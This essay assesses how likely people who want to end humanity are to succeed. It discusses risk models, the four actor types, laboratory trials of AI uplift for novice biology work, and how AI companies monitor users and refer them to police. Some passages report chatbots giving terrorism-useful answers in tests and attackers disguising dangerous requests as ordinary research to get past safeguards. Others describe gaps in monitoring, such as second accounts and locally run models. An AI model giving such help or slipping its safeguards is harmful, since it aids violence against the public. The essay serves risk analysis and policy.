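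Biotechnology could make *E* much larger. To gauge this, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found 1,555,661 authors' names, about 179,765 of which appeared on five or more papers. He doesn't think all these people could engineer a deadly organism now, but he thinks a few innovations could soon raise *E* to 10,000. If *P* were one in 10 million, civilization would then have a 1 percent chance of ending within ten years and a 50 percent chance of ending within 700. If all 179,765 of the more prolific authors had the means, the chance would reach 50 percent after about 39 years.

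Sotos also imagines hospitals employing a million people who engineer viruses to treat cancer patients. For the risk of catastrophe to stay at 1 percent per decade, each person's chance of causing one would have to be below one in a billion per year, which he thinks may be impossible "given human nature".

PubMed gives a rough idea of *E*, but nothing in the paper measures *P*. *P* also covers every reason someone might trigger the weapon, including greed and ineptitude, so even an accurate figure would not tell us how many people are omnicidal. The model is more useful for working out how rare dangerous people would have to be. For civilization to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years while 179,765 people could end it, each person's chance of doing so could be no more than about one in 260 million per year. People in very few professions could guarantee a rate that low, even for accidents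 alone.

An average also hides the most dangerous people. Sotos points out that if one person learned the technology specifically to end civilization, it would not matter how harmless everyone else was. He concludes that his survival times are best cases, because any variation around the average chance would shorten them. He is right if people differ from one another, but not if we are just unsure what *P* is. If the total risk is definitely 0.1 percent a year, civilization has a 37 percent chance of surviving for 1,000 years. If the risk is equally likely to be zero or 0.2 percent, the average risk is the same, but the chance of survival is 57 percent.

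### Why groups should be rarer than individuals

A lone actor's reason for wanting to end humanity can be entirely private, but Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that the members of a group usually need to share one. If one person in 100 million were omnicidal and people formed groups at random, the chance that all members of a five-person group were omnicidal would be one in 10⁴⁰.

People do not form groups at random. They can find each other online, as Guy Bartkus and Daniel Park apparently did, and a leader can persuade or deceive followers. So omnicidal groups are probably much more common than this calculation implies, but forming one still requires people to find one another and agree, which a lone actor does not have to do.

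Aum Shinrikyo and RISE are among the best-known cases of mass-casualty plots, but they are weak evidence that groups are more likely than individuals to want to end humanity. Both expected some people to survive, and groups are easier to notice because they have recruits, defectors and rented buildings.

### Which type is rarest?

The table ranks the four types by how many people in each probably want every human dead. The order would be different if the table counted everyone who shares the underlying belief or grievance.

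| Type | Rank, from most common to rarest | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | 1 | Any private reason will do, and nobody else has to share it | Moderate |
| Apocalyptic believer | 2 | Belief in a coming end is very common, though most believers expect survivors | Low |
| Environmental militant | 3 | Militants are few, and most want some people left | Low |
| Moral idealist | 4 | Few people hold the relevant theories, and no known attacker has clearly acted on one | Low to moderate |

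Lone actors probably come first partly because any case that fits none of the other types usually ends up there.

Apocalyptic believers rank second only because the pool of people who might become dangerous is so large. IFLScience's *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end* reports a survey of 3,400 people in which 28.9 percent agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Hardly any of them want to help bring that about. Under the strict definition of omnicide, environmental militants might deserve second place instead, because the doctrines of the best-known apocalyptic groups allowed for some survivors, while the Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto allowed for none.

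Moral idealists could also be more common than their rank suggests. If 100 million people expect the world to end soon and one in 50 million of them wants to kill everyone, there are two such people. If one in a thousand of the roughly 10,000 members of Reddit's banned efilism group wanted to kill everyone, there would be ten.

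## Could any of them succeed?

The danger depends on whether an attempt could work, as well as on how many people want to end humanity. Kallenborn and Ackerman find three ways terrorists could destroy humanity or civilization: attacking, sabotaging something that protects humanity, and causing damage that nobody planned.

### Three pathways

A few people can't kill billions without a tool or an event that greatly multiplies the damage they can do. In a direct attack, they use a weapon of their own. Kallenborn and Ackerman think biotechnology is the only existing technology that could plausibly provide a powerful enough weapon, because living things copy themselves and can spread without further help. Even so, natural limits and public health measures make it very hard for any disease to kill everyone. Terrorists who built or stole a nuclear weapon could destroy a city, but they couldn't get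 enough weapons to threaten the species. Kallenborn and Ackerman put the immediate risk from superintelligent AI and self-copying microscopic robots at zero because neither existed when they were writing. They expected the risk to rise as soon as anyone invented either.

In an indirect attack, terrorists get somebody else to do the killing, most plausibly by provoking a nuclear war between states. The arsenals already exist, so the terrorists don't have to build anything comparable. But political and military leaders have to react exactly as the terrorists hope, which is likely only if their states are already close to war.

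The second pathway is what Kallenborn and Ackerman call an existential spoiler. If a huge asteroid were heading for Earth, for example, a saboteur who delayed a space agency's deflection mission for long enough could end humanity without directly harming anyone. This might take no more skill than many terrorists already have. In an interview with the University at Albany, Ackerman called spoilers "much more plausible" than a direct attack (Stone, 2023, *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*).

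Sabotaging efforts to prevent a catastrophe is easier than causing one, but it only works if a catastrophe is already on its way. In 2022 astronomers found an asteroid one to two kilometres wide, but they don't expect it to cross Earth's orbit for centuries. If an asteroid that size threatened Earth once every 500,000 years, and terrorists sabotaged every mission to stop one, they would add a risk of 1 in 500,000 per year. Slower dangers leave time to recover from sabotage. If someone bombed a climate summit, governments could hold another.

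A saboteur could also endanger humanity without wanting to end it. For example, environmental militants might wreck a climate-cooling project because they think it harms nature.

The third pathway, systemic harm, doesn't require anyone to want extinction. After an ordinary terrorist attack with a disease, governments might restrict biological research so tightly that scientists lack the tools to fight the next natural pandemic. Or a government might divert money from preparing for other disasters to counterterrorism. It might even remove the safeguards from a powerful AI system in its hurry to find the attackers. Torres would call these outcomes error rather than terror, and listing the people who want everyone dead would do little to prevent them.

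Kallenborn and Ackerman compare the pathways by how much an attacker must want existential harm, how capable the attacker must be, and how much depends on circumstances. The table describes their reasoning in words.

| Pathway | Wish for extinction or collapse | Capability needed | Dependence on circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Strong | Extraordinary | Comparatively low, once a suitable weapon exists |
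| Indirect attack | Strong | High | High, because other people must react as planned |
| Spoiler | Usually strong | Often modest | Very high, because a catastrophe must already be approaching |
| Systemic harm | None | Anything from low to high | Higher when capability is low |

The last row reflects a trade-off between ability and luck. A crude assassination might start a war between great powers, but only in very unusual circumstances. A nuclear explosion in a major city would be much more likely to have grave consequences, whatever the circumstances, but hardly any terrorist could cause one. An attacker would therefore need exceptional ability or luck on every pathway.

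Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term". Ackerman told Stone that he wouldn't lose sleep over it at the moment. This seems right for 2023, but they called their ratings preliminary and gave no figures, so "extremely low" could mean anything from one in 10,000 per year to one in a billion. They also warned that advances such as AI might lower the barriers considerably, so their conclusion could go out of date quickly.

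### Passing every step

A direct attack with a disease would take several steps, and failing at any of them would stop it. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models this mathematically as a "risk chain" of *N* steps from an actor's intention to a biological event. More powerful actors, meaning those with more skill and resources, are more likely to pass each step. The chance of passing follows an S-shaped curve, so it is close to zero for the weakest actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty. In the model, power follows a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare.

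As an invented example of how the model works, suppose there are five steps and each of 1,000 amateurs has a 10 percent chance of passing each one. Each amateur's chance of passing all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so the expected number of successes among all 1,000 is 0.01. A single well-resourced actor with a 70 percent chance at each step has a 0.7⁵ chance of passing all five, or about 17 percent, which makes that actor about 17 times as likely to succeed as all the amateurs combined.

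The result changes quickly if there are fewer steps.

| Steps | Expected successes, 1,000 amateurs | Expected successes, one well-resourced actor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.49 |

Sandberg and Nelson's results show the same pattern. If an event occurred, they would expect a powerful actor to be responsible, even though weak ones are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source. When some steps are harder than others, the hardest one matters most. In the example, if one step gave each amateur only a 1 in 100,000 chance, the expected number of successes among all 1,000 could never exceed 0.01, however easy the other steps became.

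Technology could also make each step easier without removing any. If the amateurs' chance at each of the five steps doubled to 20 percent, their expected successes would rise 32-fold, to 0.32, and they would overtake the well-resourced actor. But that actor would probably use the same technology. If its chance of failing at each step halved, from 30 to 15 percent, its chance of success would rise to 0.44, keeping it ahead. So better tools for everyone could make the world much more dangerous without making amateurs the main danger.

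"Amateurs" is also a misleading category if a few of them are trained scientists. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 are, and that each has a 50 percent chance of success at each step. The expected number of successes is then 0.31 for those ten and about 0.01 for the other 990. The disgruntled postdoc in the full title of Sandberg and Nelson's paper may therefore be a bigger worry than a large number of hobbyists.

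Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step in creating a new disease with global consequences is vastly harder than the others, and that neither biotechnology nor AI makes it much easier because it depends on the world outside the laboratory. He concludes that only a well-resourced actor deliberately trying to do harm could succeed. He presents this as a challenge to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says attribute most of the danger to small actors, but they also expect a powerful perpetrator, so the two papers largely agree. His estimate that the step is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than earlier ones is a theoretical judgment, made "in the absence of empirical data". But if he is even roughly right, help with the easier steps would make little difference.

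Sandberg and Nelson's chain also ends well before extinction. A successful attack could kill no one, a hundred people or millions. *Exaggerating the risks part 13*, an essay sceptical of large estimates of biological risk, notes that disease has caused only one confirmed extinction of a mammal, a rat on the remote Christmas Island. It adds that simple public health measures may have cut Covid-19 cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. An engineered disease might not behave like natural ones, so the record of past extinctions is only a rough guide. But to cause human extinction, the disease would have to reach isolated communities on every continent while survivors tried to stop it.

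### What attackers do with AI

The best evidence about how AI helps attackers comes from ordinary terrorism. ICCT, a counterterrorism research centre in The Hague, has identified at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. Its October 2026 review, *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, analyses twelve violent plots that AI chatbots supported. The review opens with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with some help from AI. (Guy Bartkus, the Palm Springs bomber, also used a chatbot to research explosives.)

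These cases show that attackers use chatbots, but not that they would have failed without them. Chatbots, like search engines, are now so common that a plotter who never used one would be a little unusual. ICCT also cites a test of 27 AI models by the organization Tech Against Terrorism, in which a third of the models gave answers to terrorism-related requests that the testers thought would be useful to terrorists. So safeguards stop some requests but are far from reliable.

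Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told a Cambridge University researcher that they were very enthusiastic about AI. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, some said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, but its use of AI "remains conventional". This fits the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists will adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to hide and available off the shelf, which Broekaret and Clarke discuss in an article on the Islamic State. A chatbot meets that description but a biological weapons programme does not, so terrorists may keep using advanced AI mainly to improve their bombs.

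### Can a chatbot replace a scientist?

AI helps beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed both experts and novices who had only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), an overview of such studies, puts the improvement in accuracy at 4.16-fold. OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026).

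Results in laboratory work have been very different. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 access to leading AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human instruction on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. The versions of the AI models used in the study lacked the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

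Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The result is weaker evidence that AI is useless than it sounds, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further on average, and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This probably rules out a fivefold improvement from mid-2025 models, but not a doubling.

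The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into a complete project. It was also harder in some ways, because participants could work only four hours a day and couldn't study at home, whereas a determined attacker could spend years on the project. Of the 153 paid volunteers, 25 dropped out or missed too many sessions, which suggests that it's hard to keep at frustrating work even for eight weeks.

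The results surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people with expertise in biosecurity, virology or forecasting to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group would succeed. The virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40 percent, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for beginners.

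The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after they learned the results. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they would raise it to 0.7 percent. They evidently thought that novices' lack of laboratory skill was only one of the things preventing such an outbreak. 100,000 deaths would be about one in every 80,000 people alive.

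### Has newer AI changed the answer?

Hong and colleagues tested models that are now well over a year old. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the research institute RAND. They looked at one task in detail and found that the AI models had often given wrong advice. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials, only 29 ended up with an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Those 29 may have been the more capable participants, so we can't assume that the others would have done as well with better advice. But bad advice clearly accounts for some of the failures that people had blamed on poor manual skill.

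Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so they think future trials might find a larger effect. The forecasters were more cautious. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Their earlier forecasts had been much too high, so they may have overcorrected.

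No published laboratory trial seems to have settled this yet. The newest trial, in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), asked novices to write a plan but did not test whether it would work in a laboratory. The trial was small, and its results were not statistically significant. It also compared two AI models, so it did not measure how much either would help someone who otherwise had only the internet. Reflection, which makes Beam, is in the early stages of running laboratory trials.

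In the meantime, developers have to judge the danger themselves. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its 2026 model Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher. It had made the same judgment about the earlier Mythos 5, but called it "much less clear" than for previous models and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

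The higher threshold matters more for extinction, since doctors and governments already know something about how to respond to known weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic's determination rested mostly on tests in which experts and non-experts tried to get useful help from the model and found its strategic judgment and original ideas weak. Such tests are slow, and a more skilled team might get more out of the same model, but they are closer to what an attacker would do than a multiple-choice exam is.

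Anthropic seems to worry more about experts than about novices. It first released its Fable 5 model with nearly all biology questions blocked, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five worrying cases of people using Claude for biology, and *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) notes that the users were scientists. Ordinary research can also look dangerous, so these cases aren't evidence that any of the users wanted to kill people. But they do fit the arithmetic of the risk chain, in which a few trained people matter more than many beginners.

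### Is hands-on skill a lasting barrier?

Sceptics think most people would fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the skill that no one can learn from a text. The strongest historical evidence comes from the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African weapons programmes as well as Aum Shinrikyo's. According to a review on Eukaryote Writes Blog, all five achieved little of military use despite enormous spending. Expertise stayed with particular people, and secrecy kept colleagues from sharing it. Secrecy also forced managers to trust reports they couldn't check.

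Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic skills, so relying on attackers' inexperience is a poor security strategy. They and their SecureBio colleagues have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* similarly argues that past bioterrorism was rare and feeble mainly because of technological limits, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they could.

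In Hong and colleagues' trial, very few novices completed the core tasks, even with a laboratory provided, which supports the sceptics. But more than half of the internet group grew cells successfully, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher. Bad advice also caused many of the failures in another task, and better models can fix that problem.

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides considering different attacks. Jia and colleagues mean the simplest way to cause harm, and they may well be right that a beginner could learn enough for that. Montague means a new disease that spreads around the world. The first might satisfy a murderer, but an omnicidal person needs something worse than either. So bioterrorism could become much easier before anyone was able to end humanity.

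Machines might eventually do the laboratory work as well. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory project, involving harmless organisms, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself. If AI could run a real laboratory from start to finish, a novice's lack of laboratory skill would no longer matter. The novice would still need access to the laboratory, and its owners could refuse dangerous orders.

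### Which type is most capable?

A well-funded group of apocalyptic believers is probably the most capable of the four types today. No other group or person described here could match Aum's resources, and even Aum failed in its attempts to use biological weapons. Believers could also obstruct efforts to prevent a catastrophe. For example, a group that saw an approaching asteroid as the promised end might try to stop a space agency from deflecting it.

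Environmental militants such as RISE have had far fewer resources. Their cause also limits their options, because a nuclear war or an asteroid would harm the species they want to save. They seem more likely to cause existential harm by accident, for instance by sabotaging a climate project, than to succeed in killing everyone deliberately.

Moral idealists have no track record, unless we count Bartkus. In principle they could be educated and patient. But a negative utilitarian who also counted animal suffering would have to end nearly all life on Earth, which is much harder than killing every human. An incoming asteroid might suit them best, because they would only need to stop other people from deflecting it.

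Lone actors are the weakest on average, but AI could make the biggest difference to them. They have no colleagues to ask for help, and anyone they did ask might go to the police, as RISE's recruits did. A chatbot could provide some of that help without the problems of secrecy and mistrust that hampered the old weapons programmes. It would help a trained scientist with a private grievance much more than it would help an angry teenager, who would still have to learn the work and stay angry long enough to finish it.

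## Could they be detected in time?

Groups give other people the most to notice because they need supplies and recruits, and a recruit can go to the police, as happened with RISE. But Aum Shinrikyo was conspicuous for years, and its members murdered a lawyer's family more than five years before the police prepared to raid it.

Lone attackers have no recruits to betray them, though they often tell someone what they are thinking. Moral idealists may be the hardest to spot. Publishing an argument that extinction would be good is legal. Karim Akerma, who came close to publishing one, says he would not press a button that ended humanity. Someone who accepted the same argument and meant to act on it would have good reason to say nothing.

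The most capable attackers are usually the easiest to notice. The worrying exception is a trained scientist who can work alone and whose purchases would look normal for the job.

### What attackers tell other people

Researchers call this kind of disclosure leakage, a term that comes from the study of school shootings. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a systematic review, defines it as any communication to a third party about an offence that someone intends or plans. The review also uses a broader term, "leaking", which includes fantasies, an interest in earlier attackers and visible preparations. Behaviour counts as leaking only if someone who might disapprove could have noticed it in time to intervene. A finding that attackers leaked in this sense therefore means, by definition, that somebody could have noticed the behaviour, but not that they could have known the person was serious.

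*Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* examined 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Before attacking, 79 of them (46.5 percent) had communicated an intent to do harm. Only 35, about a fifth of all the shooters, had revealed specific plans for a mass shooting, while the other 44 had talked about violence in more general terms. Most of the 79 told someone in person (52), and three told a mental health professional. Only 10 communicated their intent online, though people who attacked in the 1970s had almost no way to do so.

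The study leaves out people who never became mass shooters because their friends reported them in time, so the true rate of leakage among people planning an attack may be higher than 46.5 percent. Like the surveys of omnicidal people, it also leaves out everyone who made similar remarks and then did nothing.

Terrorists also leak their intentions. The British defence think tank RUSI (2016) built a database of 120 lone actors from across Europe and found that they had often announced their intent, which made them more visible than people sometimes assume. Similar evidence about political and religious attacks prompted *Leaking in terrorist attacks*, a review of the international literature.

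It is uncertain whether someone planning to kill everyone would leak their plans as often as shooters do. Engineering a disease would take much longer than preparing a shooting, which leaves more time for a careless remark. But a person who expects no survivors has no audience to impress, and a patient, educated attacker would also know that plots often fail because someone talks.

### Ten people in 100 million

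Even a very good test for omnicidal people would mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose 10 people in a country of 100 million would try to kill everyone, and a test identifies nine of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1 percent of the rest of the population. It would produce about 100,000 false alarms, so a flagged person would have about a one in 11,000 chance of being dangerous. If checking each flagged person took an investigator one week, checking them all would take about 2,000 investigators a year.

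Reducing the error rate helps, but it has to fall a very long way.

| Share of harmless people wrongly flagged | False alarms | Chance that a flagged person is a true case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 1 in 111,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.00001% (1 in 10 million) | 10 | About 1 in 2 |

No test of beliefs or personality is likely to come close to the last row. The example also assumes a fairly generous rate of one omnicidal person per 10 million. If the rate were one per 100 million, each true case would come with 100,000 false alarms.

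One solution is to test people twice. If a second test were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would cut the 100,000 false alarms to about 100 and still catch eight of the ten. But the mistakes would probably not be independent. If both tests rely on what a person has written, a teenager whose violent stories cause a false alarm on the first will probably cause one on the second. A second test works much better if it checks something different, such as whether the person has bought any dangerous materials.

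Screening by belief alone is usually far worse than the test in the example. At the rate in the American survey described earlier, screening 100 million people for the belief that the world will end in their lifetime would flag about 29 million of them. Screening for a rarer belief would flag fewer people. If one of the roughly 10,000 members of Reddit's banned efilism group were dangerous, membership would be about as informative as the test. But it would miss dangerous people who never joined, and most of the people it flagged would be harmless pessimists.

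Screening for suicidal feelings would be no better, though Torres made indifference to one's own survival a condition of true omnicide. According to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations that suggested they were considering suicide. Practically none of them are a danger to humanity, and many might stop asking for help if they thought it would get them investigated. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

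Beliefs are more useful once there is some other reason for suspicion. A farmer who buys ammonium nitrate almost certainly wants it for farming, but investigators should visit a man who has no land, buys it, and writes that life on Earth should end. Both kinds of evidence were available before the Palm Springs bombing, but no agency had really been tracking either of the men involved.

### A unit to watch for the end of the world

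Kallenborn and Ackerman want governments to make someone in their intelligence or police agencies responsible for understanding and identifying groups that want to end humanity or civilization. Because such groups are so rare, the job wouldn't necessarily need a separate office. It could be an extra duty for existing staff, or go to specialists who come together when a particular threat arises. These specialists could also share information with other countries, including hostile ones.

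They would watch at least three types of organization:

- known terrorist groups that openly want existential harm
- factions that want it within terrorist groups that mostly don't
- organizations with active apocalyptic beliefs that have never engaged in terrorism

Watching terrorist groups raises few legal difficulties. Kallenborn and Ackerman accept that watching peaceful believers is likely to conflict with freedom of religion and speech in open societies. Yet early warning would be most valuable there, because Aum was a peaceful organization with odd beliefs before it turned to murder. Most peaceful groups with odd beliefs never turn violent, as the false alarms that Meggitt collected after 1995 suggest.

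An agency could reduce the conflict by using doctrine only to decide whose crimes to take more seriously. Aum gave the police plenty of ordinary reasons to investigate, including a family's disappearance. If detectives had known that the main suspects expected a final war, they might have looked sooner at what the group was buying. This approach would still miss a group that broke no laws until its first attack, but it wouldn't require keeping files on harmless congregations.

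The proposal also does not cover individuals, since all three entries on the list are organizations. A government could abuse it, too. Kallenborn and Ackerman themselves ask what would happen if a state that saw no real danger to humanity used existential terrorism as an excuse for brutality.

### Screening people with dangerous access

Screening is much more practical when only a few people can do the damage. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that organizations such as NASA might need to screen insiders for "extreme misanthropy" before a mission to deflect an asteroid. They also worry that if building a superintelligent AI required a huge data centre, a radicalized computer scientist who already worked at one might be able to do it, even though most terrorists couldn't.

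Suppose 10,000 people have this sort of access. The test from the earlier example would wrongly flag about 10 of them, few enough for an employer to interview each one carefully. But if one person in 10 million is omnicidal, the expected number among the staff is 0.001, so all 10 are almost certainly innocent. The real number of omnicidal staff might be higher, because someone who wanted to end humanity would have a reason to apply for the job.

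Vetting can fail even when an employer has strong reasons to be careful. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefence scientist with authorized access to anthrax, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. Staff may also hide depression or anger if admitting it could end their careers, which would make the people who most need help harder to find.

Limiting what any single person can do is often safer than relying on judgments of their character. Kallenborn and Ackerman think that controls such as permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, probably leave little chance of one insider launching a weapon alone. These locks work whether the insider is omnicidal, drunk or just mistaken. An insider could still help outside hackers get past a system's defences, so employers need both locks and vetting.

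### Watching everyone

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a "high-tech panopticon" that might protect civilization if a technology ever let almost anyone devastate it. Everyone would have to wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones, and AI would interpret the recordings as they came in. If it detected something suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station would look at the feed, and could ask the wearer for an explanation or send the police. Bostrom claimed that very effective policing of this kind might be one of the few ways to save the world if it turns out to be that vulnerable, but he did not recommend building such a system today.

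The system can tolerate many false alarms because it monitors what people do, and an officer can check most alarms quickly. If it wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each day, officers would have to review 8 million feeds. At five minutes each, that would take about 83,000 people working full time, and many countries employ more police than that.

A camera is less helpful when dangerous work looks like ordinary work. An officer watching a biologist move clear liquids between tubes could not tell whether the biologist was making a vaccine or a weapon. The surveillance system would also need to cover every country, since an attacker could move to one that refused to join.

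The most serious objection to total surveillance is about who would control it. A government that could see and hear everyone could stop any opposition before it started, so a dictatorship that took over the system might never fall. Torres counts a permanent world dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, so the system could cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe how governments might adopt total surveillance after a major attack out of a real concern for security, and authoritarians might exploit it later. If Ćirković is right that totalitarianism radicalizes people, the system would also produce more of the people it was meant to catch.

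Bostrom was aware of the danger of tyranny. His argument is hard to dismiss if civilization will certainly be destroyed otherwise, but nobody has shown that we face that choice. As long as engineering a disease still takes rare skills and special materials, governments can monitor laboratories and suppliers without watching every home.

### How AI companies look for violent users

An attacker who asks a chatbot rather than a colleague for help avoids a human witness but leaves a written record that a company can search. According to Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*, a 16-year-old in Finland spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three classmates in May 2025.

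According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems scan what users write, and trained staff read the conversations the systems flag. Staff can dismiss a case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. If they find an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

OpenAI had loosened its criteria before it published this policy. In June 2025 its systems flagged an account, and staff banned the user but decided that the case did not meet the threshold for telling the police. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company would refer the same account if it discovered it today, because its criteria no longer require a user to discuss a target, a means and a time. The ban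 had not ended the killer's access to ChatGPT. O'Leary also admitted that the killer had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the killer's name became public.

We can't tell whether a referral would have prevented the attack, because the attack came eight months after the ban and the police might have found nothing to act on. Jung (2026), a lawyer writing for the Korean news site iNews24, explains that companies may face negligence claims if they stay silent and privacy claims if they report a user. Companies that look for dangerous users may even end up with more legal responsibility than companies that never look. Victims, families and the provincial government have sued OpenAI. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) notes that Canadian and US law allow but don't require companies to disclose user data in an emergency.

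OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users a year earlier, so this is roughly one referral for every 4 million users. A system that flagged 0.1 percent of users would have flagged 800,000 people. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline for its figure, so outsiders can't tell whether it is high or low, or how many of the people referred were dangerous. The company plans to publish its first safety report on violence in early 2027.

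One of Anthropic's referrals to law enforcement shows how hard it can be to judge a threat. In September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told the company's chatbot, Claude, that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had got a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, and staff reviewed and reported them. Deputies arrested her, and prosecutors charged her with a felony for what she wrote. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, reports that she later said she used AI like a "diary". Eric Harris also kept a violent diary, but most such diaries don't lead to an attack.

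Anthropic also reported threats against its own staff and offices to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) describes five that came from conversations with Claude or customer support. One user threatened to bomb the company's headquarters, but the analyst who reported it told police he did not find it credible. Another, angry about a refund, said he would bring a pistol to the office, but he lived in Oklahoma, where Anthropic has no office. A third said he had bought a rifle and had the chief executive "in his sights", but later said he had been joking. According to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), he made the threat on a Friday and Anthropic told the police the following Tuesday, which would have been too late if he had meant to act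 that weekend.

These were threats against the company itself, so they may not show how readily it reports threats against other people. Brinsa complains that Anthropic has published no threshold for referrals. Anthropic's policy on government requests makes an exception to its usual legal requirements in an emergency that may cause imminent physical harm or death. Its privacy policy is broader, allowing any disclosure the company believes in good faith is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, describes this clause as mainly legal self-protection after the lawsuits against OpenAI.

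Monitoring for violence can also expand to cover lawful dissent. Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that Anthropic listed activism as a "global threat". Monitoring activists raises a problem similar to that of watching peaceful believers, except that constitutional limits on governments don't generally apply to a private company.

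All these procedures work best against someone who threatens to attack a particular place soon. A patient person who wanted to kill everyone might spend years asking sensible questions about biology without posing an "imminent" risk. Someone who ran a downloaded model on their own computer could avoid the companies' monitoring altogether.

### Is it dangerous to publish this research?

A study of people who want to end humanity might give one of them an idea. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can already be public, because drawing attention to one idea among thousands can be enough. Bostrom called this an attention hazard.

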